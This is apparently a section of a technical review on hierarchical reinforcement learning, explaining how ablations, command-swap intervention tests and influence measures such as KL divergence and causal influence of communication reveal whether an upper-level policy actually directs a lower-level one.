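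## Removing the upper level: what ablations show

In an *ablation*, researchers remove or disable a component and see how much worse the system performs, as Hu and colleagues did when they ran their robot controller without a planner. Researchers can ablate an upper level in several ways, from deleting it to slowing it down, and these test different conditions of control.

| Ablation | Condition it tests | What else could explain the result |
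|---|---|---|
| Replace the hierarchy with a one-level policy of equal size | None separately, because all three disappear together | Exploration, computation per decision, the way rewards enter training |
| Keep the lower level and fix the command | Command variation and worker response, jointly | The fixed command may be unfamiliar or unsuitable |
| Force a new choice at every step | Command persistence | The upper level can pick the same command again; exploration changes if the agent trains this way |
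| Freeze or slow the upper level | Command variation during a task | The lower level may have no practice with outdated commands |

Replacing the whole hierarchy with a one-level agent shows whether the task needs a hierarchy, but the two need to be matched carefully for size. Johnson and Weitzenfeld's one-level agent found a shorter path than their options did, but its network was about fifty times larger. Even systems with the same number of parameters can differ in how much they compute before each action.

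Fixing the command lowers performance only if the upper level was sending different commands and the lower level was acting on them. If performance doesn't change, either condition could be missing. To narrow this down, a researcher can repeat the test with each command, for example by running an agent with each of its four options alone. If every option does as well as the full agent, the options may be copies of one another. If only one does, that option can probably handle the whole task. If none does, the agent needs to switch between them.

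Forcing Liu and Jing's trained agents to choose again at every step made little difference, so their options did not need to last more than one step. Slowing the upper level instead makes commands last longer, which tests whether they have to change during a task.

### Testing a finished agent or training a new one

In agent A, the manager reads the state and the worker follows its commands. Fixing the command at "l" cuts success from 100% to 50%, so the trained worker relied on the manager. If the worker can also see the state and its training continues with the command still fixed, it learns to pick the correct side by itself and success returns to 100%, which shows that the task doesn't require a manager.

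An ablation can therefore give opposite results depending on whether the agent trains again afterwards. The blank-instruction tests used robot policies that were already trained, so they show what those policies depended on. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained reduced versions of FeUdal Networks and compared their learning curves, which show what helps an agent learn.

An agent trained without an upper level also explores differently, so it learns from different data. Any comparison between a hierarchy and a one-level agent has to account for this.

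### Which supposed benefits Nachum and colleagues isolated

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum and colleagues tested four common explanations for the success of hierarchies:

| Supposed benefit | Why it might help | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over longer steps | Episodes are shorter for a manager that decides every ten steps, so information about rewards spreads faster | It helps, but a one-level agent can get the same benefit by adding up rewards over several steps |
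| Exploring over longer steps | A random choice that lasts several steps carries the robot farther | It helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Learning in terms of goals | Positions are easier to relate to future reward than joint torques | It has a negligible effect |
| Exploring in terms of goals | Heading for a random place is more useful than applying a random torque | It helps, with or without a hierarchy |

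The researchers began with HIRO, the best of their three hierarchical agents on the four tasks with the simulated four-legged robot. HIRO's manager normally keeps each goal for ten steps and learns from ten-step stretches of experience. They varied these two lengths independently, and trained the worker as if its goal never changed so that how long a goal lasted would not affect the worker's learning.

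When the manager learned from single steps, performance fell sharply in the maze and in the task of pushing a block out of the way. Learning from any longer stretch avoided this drop, with no clear advantage to lengthening the stretch further. When the manager instead chose a new goal at every step while gathering experience, the maze results did not change, but in the other three tasks, keeping goals longer tended to help. Even with a new goal at every step, the hierarchy often made progress where ordinary one-level agents had made almost none, so keeping goals longer could not by itself explain the difference.

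The researchers then trained a one-level "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchy. The shadow agent chose joint torques directly, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchy's experience and the rest from its own. If goals made the task easier to learn, the shadow agent should have lagged behind even with good data. When it added up rewards over three steps, it roughly matched the hierarchy on three tasks and did slightly worse in the maze. One-level agents that added up rewards without the hierarchy's data still made almost no progress, so adding up rewards was not enough by itself.

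This left exploration as the likely cause, so Nachum and colleagues designed two exploration methods that don't use a hierarchy. *Explore & Exploit* trains one agent to earn task reward and another to reach random goals. At regular intervals it picks which one acts, choosing the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time. *Switching Ensemble* trains five agents on the task reward and picks one at random at each interval. Neither method has an upper level that learns which agent to use.

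Explore & Exploit performed about as well as the hierarchy except on the task combining a maze with a block, and Switching Ensemble did so except on the task of pushing a block aside. Switching agents at every step was almost always worse than letting one act for longer. Sticking with one behavior seems to help the robot explore, even if that behavior isn't chosen sensibly.

The remaining benefit came from using separate networks, which has little to do with commands. HIRO did worse when a single network with several outputs replaced its separate manager and worker networks, and the two exploration methods also did worse with a single network. Comparing a hierarchy with a one-level policy in a single network would therefore mix up the effect of an upper level with the effect of separate networks.

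The results come from specific designs, one simulated body, and five training runs per setting. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to other tasks. HIRO's worker earned reward only for reaching the goals it was given, so the manager presumably had to steer it to solve the task. A one-level agent that earns the same return is therefore not evidence that the manager lacked control.

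### Options that cover for one another

Nachum and colleagues credited hierarchies with exploring better than one-level agents. Liu and Jing consider their own result consistent with this, although they traced the benefit of extra options to poor exploration one level lower, inside the sub-policies.

The problem begins with the way option-critic adjusts an option's preference for an action it has just taken. The change is proportional to

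advantage × (1 − probability of the action)

Once a small advantage has pushed an action's probability above 99.9%, the second factor is below 0.001, so later experience with that action hardly changes its preference. The option almost never selects other actions, so it stays stuck with this one even if it was a poor choice.

Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*. An option is necrotic in a state if it has converged on an action that no optimal policy takes there. They could check this cell by cell because their four-room maze is small enough to solve exactly.

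Exploration can quickly free the options. In the comparison of matched copies described earlier, the agents with a single option needed an average of 318.7 steps when the copies separated. Ten episodes later, the copies that then took random actions needed 156.1 steps. They finished at 55.4, while the others finished at 306.7.

Adding options also shortens the path, so Liu and Jing looked at what happened to each option as they added more. The table comes from a version of the maze with a penalty for every step and frequent jumps to random cells.

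| Number of options | Cells where an average option is stuck | Cells where all options are stuck | Cells where the upper level prefers a stuck option although another would work | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 59% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 59% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 59% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

The eighth option was no better than the first. Performance improved because the options got stuck in different cells, so the upper level more often had a usable one to choose. Liu and Jing call this redundant coverage.

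If the options failed independently, all eight would be stuck in about 0.594⁸, or 1.5%, of the cells. If they all failed in the same cells, the figure would be 59%. The measured figure was 3.9%, which is what about 6.2 independent options would give. Liu and Jing summarise their results as K options being equivalent to about K/2 independent ones, but that better fits their other version of the maze, which gives a reward only at the goal. There, eight options were equivalent to 4.1 independent ones.

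A redundant upper level can still influence behavior. In the 42.7% of cells where it preferred a stuck option over a working one, choosing the working option would have changed the robot's preferred action from a bad one to a good one. If a researcher fixed the command in the eight-option agent, the remaining option would presumably do about as badly as an agent trained with only one. That large drop in performance would correctly show that the agent depended on its upper level, but an agent with one option and better exploration would not need an upper level.

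The same counts help explain why extra options slowed agents whose sub-policies did explore. Going from one option to eight still reduced the share of cells where all options were stuck by 35.5 percentage points. But the share where the average option was stuck rose by 21.4 points, because the same amount of training was spread across eight options. The path became 134.9 steps longer.

The repair also worked with neural networks in two continuous versions of the maze. Agents with one option averaged 977 and 970 steps during late training, close to the limit of 1,000. Random actions reduced this to 299 and 250, and a bonus for varied actions reduced it to 207 and 156. Liu and Jing could not check which states were stuck in these mazes, because their test requires knowing the acceptable actions in every state. So the evidence for redundant coverage itself comes from a small, exactly solvable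 grid and one family of algorithms. This is a good reason to repair the sub-policies before crediting a hierarchy, but other hierarchies may help for other reasons.

### A puzzle solver with a slow and a fast module

The same question came up outside reinforcement learning with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters and learns from puzzles with known answers. A slow module, H, is supposed to plan, while a fast module, L, works out the details. The two repeatedly update a shared internal state. An outer loop then feeds the result back through the whole model to refine its answer.

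Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured 32% on hidden tasks and then looked for the source of this performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) describes its experiment replacing HRM's two modules with a transformer, a standard kind of neural network, that had about the same number of parameters. The rest of the training procedure stayed the same.

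The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even without any tuning. With one pass through the outer loop, the two did equally well. HRM did better with more passes, but it also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference. The outer loop mattered much more than the modules. One round of refinement raised performance by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled performance.

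The loop helped mainly during training. When tested with a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Removing the loop only after training would therefore have understated its contribution.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight, keeping the total number of layers the same. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, this version did about as well as the one with both modules. They disagree with ARC Prize about how much the refinement loop matters after training. In their experiments, letting the trained model stop as soon as it judged a puzzle solved raised accuracy from about 55% to over 90%, whereas ARC Prize found that refinement mattered less after training than during it. The two groups used different puzzles, but neither found much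 benefit from the hierarchy.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a simpler model in which one network does the work of both modules. It solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82.4% for the same design with separate networks. Using separate networks also doubled the parameter count, from 5 to 10 million. Adding layers lowered accuracy too, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting on only 1,000 training puzzles. The five-point gap may therefore reflect the model's size more than its division into two levels.

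The model still needed two internal states. With only one, accuracy fell to 71.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation is that one state holds the current answer and the other holds the reasoning behind it, so neither is a plan for the other to carry out. A single network could replace both modules, but the information that passed between them was still useful.

HRM is an imperfect parallel to a robot's hierarchy because its answer comes from the slow module, while a robot's actions come from the lower level. The ablations show that these puzzles do not require two modules on different timescales. But none of them changed the slow module's output alone, so they do not measure how much one module influenced the other.

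### Slowing the upper level of a robot

In a dual-system robot policy, researchers can slow the upper level and let the lower level continue with an old command. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) warns that a lower level trained only on fresh commands may perform poorly with old ones. A drop in performance could therefore mean that the robot needed newer information or that it was not trained to handle the delay. The paper addresses this by training with commands up to about a second old.

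*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports the effect of training the lower level on outdated commands. Without this training, a system whose lower level kept acting on old commands did slightly worse on 50 simulated tasks than one whose robot waited for each new command. The training raised the faster system's success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on model size, and put it ahead at all four sizes.

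This shows that the original loss came at least partly from a mismatch between training and use. But the recovery does not show that the commands were unimportant, because the retrained lower level may have learned to use old commands better or to rely more on its own camera. The camera clearly helped, since success in the 4-billion-parameter version was 69.5% with a separate image encoder for the lower level and 55.0% without it. To find out whether the commands had lost influence, researchers would have to change them in both versions of the system.

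*OpenHelix* avoided the problem of retraining by slowing the upper level only during testing. The lower level had trained with a fresh command at every step, so it had no chance to adapt to the delay. Slowing the upper level probably made little difference because the command barely changed during a task, so an outdated command was almost the same as a new one.

### When a drop misleads

A drop in performance can show that a system needs some input on its command channel without showing that the upper level's choices direct it. The earlier worker with a projected goal w is an extreme case. Swapping one of its manager's usual goals for another hardly changes its actions, but disabling the manager by setting w to 0 makes the worker act at random, and success falls to 50%. This drop could be mistaken for evidence of strong control by the manager.

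Real systems can also fail because the two levels no longer fit together. In *OpenHelix*, a small network translates the upper model's vector into a form that the lower level can use. When the researchers skipped training this translator first, the robot completed no tasks in any of the three variants tested. With that training, the same variants averaged between 3.3 and 3.5 tasks out of five. The complete failure presumably reflects broken training more than the loss of direction from the upper level.

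Researchers disagree about how much a gain from communication proves. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) treats an increase in reward from adding a message channel as sufficient evidence that messages influence the agents that receive them. In one game, adding the channel raised reward by 0.807 with the paper's method and lowered it by 0.030 with a basic method. Lazaridou and Baroni's point about the channel's extra capacity counts against that inference. The paper's method also trains agents to reconstruct what they observe, which could explain some of the gain if the agents without a channel didn't have the same training.

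The objection is weaker if researchers leave the channel in place and hold the message constant only after training, because the network keeps its capacity and everything it has learned. A drop in performance then shows that the receiver is sensitive to its input, though the receiver may never have encountered that message in that situation.

### When the absence of a drop misleads

Performance can also stay the same after an ablation even when the commands fully control the robot. Suppose the goal in the four rooms lies diagonally opposite the start, and the routes through the east and south hallways are equally long. The manager picks each route half the time, and the worker always follows. Fixing the command at "east" then leaves the return unchanged, but an operator who sends "south" would still change the robot's route.

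The choice of test tasks can also hide influence. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did as well on LIBERO's object tasks as it did with the real one, but it usually failed where one scene allowed ten different tasks. In *OpenHelix*, adding an upper model without the auxiliary loss hardly changed the results on standard instructions but improved them on reworded ones.

Agent C's worker responds to "r", but its manager never sends that command, so no ablation that keeps the usual "l" would reveal the response. This limitation matters to someone who wants to intervene.

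## Changing the commands: intervention tests and influence measures

Agent C's worker would turn right if it received "r", but the only way to find this out is to send "r". In an intervention test, a researcher takes over the command channel, sends chosen commands and records how the lower level responds.

### Running the test

In a simulator, the test has six steps:

1. Run the complete agent as usual and save a random sample of the moments when the upper level issues a command. Each saved copy must include the state of the simulator, any memory the lower level has, and the random-number generator.
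2. For each saved moment, choose several commands, including the one the upper level actually sent.
3. Restart from the saved copy under each command. Stop the upper level from choosing again for as long as a command normally lasts, say ten steps.
4. Repeat with 20 random seeds, using the same 20 for every command.
5. Compare the first actions, the paths and the places where the paths end.
6. Average over the saved moments. Since they are a random sample of normal operation, common situations automatically count for more.

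With 200 saved moments and four commands, this takes 160,000 simulated steps, about a third of what Johnson and Weitzenfeld allowed for training one option-critic agent.

Using the same random seed for each command separates the effect of the command from chance. Suppose a worker goes left with probability 0.9 when the command is "left" and 0.1 when it is "right". At each step, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes left if the number is below that probability. With the same number for both commands, its actions differ whenever the number is between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of the time. If the worker ignored its commands, the two actions would never differ. With fresh random numbers, the actions would differ 18% of the time even between two runs under the same command.

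Once two paths have separated, the same random number acts in different places, and a small early difference can grow into a large one by chance. Averages over many seeds show whether a command moves the robot consistently in one direction. Noise on a real robot can't be repeated exactly, so researchers can run the same command several times from nearly the same position and use the spread of those runs as a baseline.

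A single recorded run cannot replace this comparison. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hunting game in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message. A blind teammate then reverses direction and approaches the prey. The message probably caused the turn, but the teammate might have turned anyway. Rerunning that step with the same seed but no broadcast would show whether the teammate still turns.

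The six steps test how the worker responds. To test persistence, a researcher can set one command by hand, then let the termination function and the upper level operate normally and count how many time steps the command lasts.

### Which commands to send

The smallest change is a swap, which replaces one command with another that the upper level also uses. It shows whether the worker responds to the command in that state. The two commands must still differ when they reach the worker, and they may not if the system compresses its goals. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) notes that a compressed goal must keep what the lower level needs to choose an action while staying simple enough for the upper level to predict. If the compression removes the difference between two hallways, for example, swapping one for the other will have no effect, even on a worker that follows every command.

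A shuffling test gives the lower level the upper level's own commands in random order. Each command appears as often as before but is no longer matched to the situation. If performance falls, the lower level was using the commands and the upper level's choices were helping. If performance stays the same, the lower level may be ignoring the commands, or the upper level may have been sending the same command every time.

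Sampling commands uniformly at random gives rarely used commands the same probability as common ones, so it shows more of what an operator could make the worker do. It often lowers performance more than shuffling does, because it includes commands that the upper level rightly avoids.

A contradictory command asks for something other than what usually happens in that situation, such as "south hallway" at a spot from which every training run went east. A worker that relies on the state goes east, and one that follows its command goes south. If it does neither, the conflict may have disrupted it. The altered instructions in LIBERO-CF are contradictory commands of this kind.

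Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, tried both noise and shuffling on a robot model called LAWA. One part of LAWA predicts a sequence of latent actions, which are compact codes for how the scene should change. Another part generates the movements while reading that sequence. Both parts run at the same rate, so LAWA is not a full hierarchy, but the latent sequence plays the role of a command. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the results were:

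| Latent sequence | Success |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.8% |
| Same codes in shuffled order | 56.4% |
| Random noise added | 52.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the movements depend on both the content and the order of the sequence. The movements are clearly sensitive to it, but a comparable model that used no latent sequence when running still succeeded in 76.3% of trials. Disrupting the sequence lowered the success rate by up to 28.6 percentage points, much more than the 4.5 points gained by having one. Much of the drop probably came from giving the model a kind of input it had never learned to handle. Researchers could test whether the sequence directs the robot by inserting one from a different task in the same scene and seeing which task the robot performs.

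### Comparing action probabilities

If the worker's network outputs action probabilities, part of the test needs no simulation. A researcher can give the network the same state with two commands and compare the results. A common measure is the KL divergence:

KL(π(·|s, g) ‖ π(·|s, g′)) = Σ π(a|s, g) log₂ [π(a|s, g) / π(a|s, g′)]

where the sum runs over the actions a. For the worker that obeys 90% of the time, this is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.54 bits. It is zero if the command makes no difference, but it has no upper limit. If "left" allows an action that "right" rules out completely, the divergence from "left" to "right" is infinite.

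Half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities is easier to interpret because it always lies between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.8, the same as the share of matched runs in which the two actions differed.

For more than two commands, researchers can use the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). It requires a distribution p(g) over the commands. The worker's average policy is

π̄(a|s) = Σ p(g) π(a|s, g)

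and the influence in state s is

CIC(s) = Σ p(g) KL(π(·|s, g) ‖ π̄(·|s))

with both sums running over the commands g. This equals the mutual information between the command and the next action when someone draws the command from p(g). With equal weights it is the information radius that Klissarov and Precup used to compare options.

The CIC depends heavily on the choice of p(g). If the 90% worker receives "left" and "right" equally often, its average policy is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the command is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the CIC is 0.53 bits. If 95% of the commands are "left", the worker goes left 86% of the time, and its average policy has an entropy of 0.58 bits. The CIC is then only 0.12 bits, although the worker has not changed.

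Whether the influence is zero depends much less on p(g). In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) studied when a robot's actions can affect an object. They proved that an effect that appears under any distribution over actions also appears under every distribution that gives each action some chance. The same reasoning applies to commands, so uniformly random commands are enough to detect any immediate influence.

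This guarantee fails when p(g) leaves out some commands, which can easily happen if p(g) comes from the upper level itself. Lowe and colleagues weight each message by the sender's probability of sending it in that situation. With these weights, agent A would score zero, because its manager sends only one command in each state. So, as before, test commands should not depend on the state.

### Messages that no one used

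Positive signaling, like command variation, concerns the sender, while positive listening, like worker response, concerns the receiver. Formally, an agent shows positive listening if there is at least one message m for which

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0

where o is the agent's observation, 0 is an all-zero message, and the distance compares the paths that the agent can be expected to follow. Lowe and colleagues call this definition very loose, since most agents will satisfy it to some degree. They also point out that an agent may react to the unfamiliar zeros even if no real message would change its behaviour. It is safer to compare two real messages.

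In their experiments, two agents could both see a table of payoffs. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate and often settled on a single action. When the payoffs changed, messages carried information about the sender's next action even if the receiver never saw the messages, which is the misleading correlation described earlier.

The messages did not help the agents. In the smallest games, the average reward was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones, and the difference was just as negligible in the larger games. Lowe and colleagues also trained networks to predict what the other agent would do. Leaving out that agent's message did not significantly reduce the networks' accuracy, because the payoffs already gave most of the same information. Similarly, when a manager's goals depend only on the state, they give little new information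 to a worker that can see that state.

The researchers then calculated the CIC in 1,000 test games of each size:

| Actions per agent | Possible messages | Lowest CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

A message with no effect should have a CIC of zero, but the lowest values in the table are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of possible messages. The published figures therefore seem to include this logarithm as an extra constant. Subtracting it leaves an average influence of about 0.022 nats (0.03 bits) in the smallest games and close to zero in the largest.

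Senders that always sent the same message in a given situation could have produced these low values. That is unlikely to be the main reason in the smallest games, where the senders' choices had an average entropy of 1.116 out of a possible 1.386. The receivers' actions barely changed when they got a different message.

Simpler checks can also be misleading. Messages still carried information about actions when the researchers left the part of the network that produces messages untrained. Inspecting the receiver's connections did not show whether the messages affected it. Weights of zero on all its message inputs would have ruled out any effect, but these weights were about as large as those on the payoffs. The results were similar when the agents remembered the last five rounds.

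### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same quantity to train agents. After a sender chooses an action or message, their method considers what else it could have chosen and how the receiver would have responded. In the notation used here, the influence of sending g is

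KL(π(·|s, g) ‖ Σ p(g′|s) π(·|s, g′))

where p(g′|s) is the sender's own probability of choosing g′. Averaged over the sender's choices, this is the CIC. Before averaging, it gives a separate score for each command. For the 90% worker whose manager sends "left" 95% of the time, sending "left" has an influence of 0.01 bits and sending "right" has 2.11 bits. The rare command therefore accounts for over 90% of the average of 0.12 bits.

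The researchers added this influence to the sender's reward in two games with five agents. In Cleanup, agents must clean a river before apples grow. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many at once. The table gives the total reward of all agents near the end of training.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89 | 485 |
| Rewarding influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
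| Rewarding influence through messages | 166 | 951 |

In one Cleanup run, an agent trained for influence moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement signaled to another agent that there was an apple just outside that agent's view. Nobody had designed this signal, and it worked because the other agent learned to respond to it.

When the agents had a message channel, influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Messages and the receivers' actions were closely related at those moments but not over whole episodes. Agents that were influenced more also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 training runs with different settings. This fits the idea that agents respond to useful messages, but more capable agents may also have been better at both listening and collecting apples.

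Jaques and colleagues suggest that rewarding influence between the parts of a single agent might help prevent collapse in hierarchical reinforcement learning, but they did not test this. Because the influence score depends on the sender's own probabilities, a manager could increase its reward by varying its commands as well as by choosing ones that change the worker's behaviour. But a high score is weaker evidence of control once training rewards it. Researchers would then need a different test, such as sending contradictory commands and recording where the robot goes.

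### One step and many

A command can have almost no effect on any single action and still change where the robot ends up. Suppose a worker moves one unit left or right at each step and obeys its command 55% of the time. If the two commands are equally common, the CIC is 0.007 bits per step, which is easily mistaken for noise.

On "right" the worker moves an average of 0.1 units to the right per step, so after 20 steps it is 2 units to the right on average. On "left" it is 2 units to the left. The two averages are 4 units apart, and the positions under each command have a standard deviation of

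√(20 × (1 − 0.1²)) ≈ 4.45 units

The commands therefore separate the averages by about 0.9 standard deviations. If the separation keeps growing for 100 steps, it reaches 20 units, or about two standard deviations.

Another way to measure the commands' influence is to send random commands, record the resulting paths, and train a predictor q(g|τ) to guess the command g from the path τ. Testing the predictor on new runs gives a lower bound on the information the path contains about the command, by the formula behind the mutual-information bonus.

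For the 55% worker, the predictor guesses correctly 55% of the time from one action. After 20 steps, the best guess is whichever direction the worker moved in more often, and it is right 67% of the time. The 20-step path contains about 0.13 bits of information, 18 times as much as a single step.

As with that bonus, the commands must not depend on the starting state. A low score is inconclusive if the predictor is weak. Comparing the end points directly is a useful check because it requires no training.

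The reverse can also happen, as with the earlier options that went right and up in different orders but ended in the same place. Whether single actions or destinations matter more depends on what the operator wants to control. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures one agent's effect on another agent's next state instead of its next action. This is closer to measuring outcomes but covers only one step.

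Trying every possible message soon takes too much computation. Lowe and colleagues recommend sampling a few messages and comparing behaviour over a limited number of steps, but leave this to future work. The procedure at the start of this section follows the same idea.

### Four ways to misread the results

**Unfamiliar commands.** Blank or zeroed commands can disrupt the worker, so researchers should take replacements from the upper level's own commands, preferably those issued in similar situations. A command the worker has seen before may still be unusual in the current state, so it helps to compare the result with the worker's behaviour in states where it normally receives that command. If "south" normally leads to steady walking but leads to stumbling in the test, the change in behaviour is weak evidence of control. The fixed random-goal test in FeUdal Networks raises a similar concern,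 because goals in that system rarely stay constant for as long as they do in the test.

A worker with memory may continue to follow an old command after receiving a new one. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold the receiver's memory fixed when they compare messages, to measure the effect of the latest message. This is the right test for an operator who wants to redirect a robot halfway through a task. But if a worker follows only the first command of each episode, the test can miss that command's influence because the command is already in the worker's memory.

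Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the receiver's memory by removing all earlier messages. They train a second policy to predict the receiver's next action from its observations and past actions alone, and measure how much the real policy differs from it. They train this second policy with zeros in place of messages, so zeros are a familiar input for it.

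This method can still underestimate how much the upper level controls the worker. If the upper level's commands depend only on what the worker also sees, the second policy can learn to predict an obedient worker perfectly. Random commands only partly solve this, because the worker's past actions may reveal a command that has been in force for several steps. It is more reliable to run each episode twice with matched seeds, using different commands from the beginning, and then repeat the test with the commands changed halfway through.

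**Influence in the wrong direction.** Like the mutual-information bonus, the CIC gives the same score to a worker that obeys 90% of the time and one that does the opposite 90% of the time. The difference

P(goes left | s, do("left")) − P(goes left | s, do("right"))

is +0.8 for the obedient worker and −0.8 for the contrary one.

Influence may also be useless or harmful. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues rewards agents for affecting others whether or not anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this risk for influence through actions, but argue that it does not arise with messages, because their receivers learn only from the task reward and can ignore unhelpful messages. A worker rewarded for obeying its manager lacks this protection. Eccles and colleagues, who reward receivers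 for reacting to messages, write that most ways of reacting are "actively unhelpful to the task". They use this reward only to get agents to start using the channel, and rely on the task reward to make the messages useful.

Averages can hide the few states where a command matters. If it matters in one state out of a hundred, a random sample of 60 states has a 55% chance of including none of them, and it takes 299 states to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers can instead take extra samples at junctions, when the upper level changes its command, and wherever the action probabilities differ most between commands. They can then weight the results by how often each kind of state occurs to get a fair average, and report the largest effects separately.

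Seitzer and colleagues show that measuring influence state by state can work well. In a simulated pick-and-place task, their measure scored 0.97 at identifying when a robot arm could affect an object, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether the arm was touching something scored 0.79. They relied on a learned model of the object's movements, whereas someone testing a worker can often read its action probabilities directly. But no sampling method will reliably find a state that occurs once in thousands of hours, so testing an emergency stop requires creating the emergency in a simulator.

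### Choosing a test

| Suspected failure | Deciding test | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| One option does everything | Count the upper level's choices and how often it makes them | It nearly always picks the same option, or chooses only once |
| The options are copies | Run each option from the same states with matched seeds | The paths are the same |
| Options end after every step | Set an option once, then let termination work normally | The option lasts about one step |
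| The worker ignores its commands | Send random commands from saved states and compare whole paths | Paths differ no more than under a repeated command |
| Goals only describe what the worker does | Request a reachable place where it would not otherwise go | It goes there no more often than under other goals |
| Only the first command counts | Change the command at the start, then halfway through | Only the change at the start has an effect |
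| Commands trigger the wrong behaviour | Send contradictory commands and record the direction | Behaviour changes consistently, but seldom as requested |
| Commands matter only in rare states | Take extra samples at junctions and compare state by state | The average is near zero, but a few states show large effects |
| Unfamiliar input caused the drop in an ablation | Use the upper level's own commands from similar states | The drop mostly disappears |
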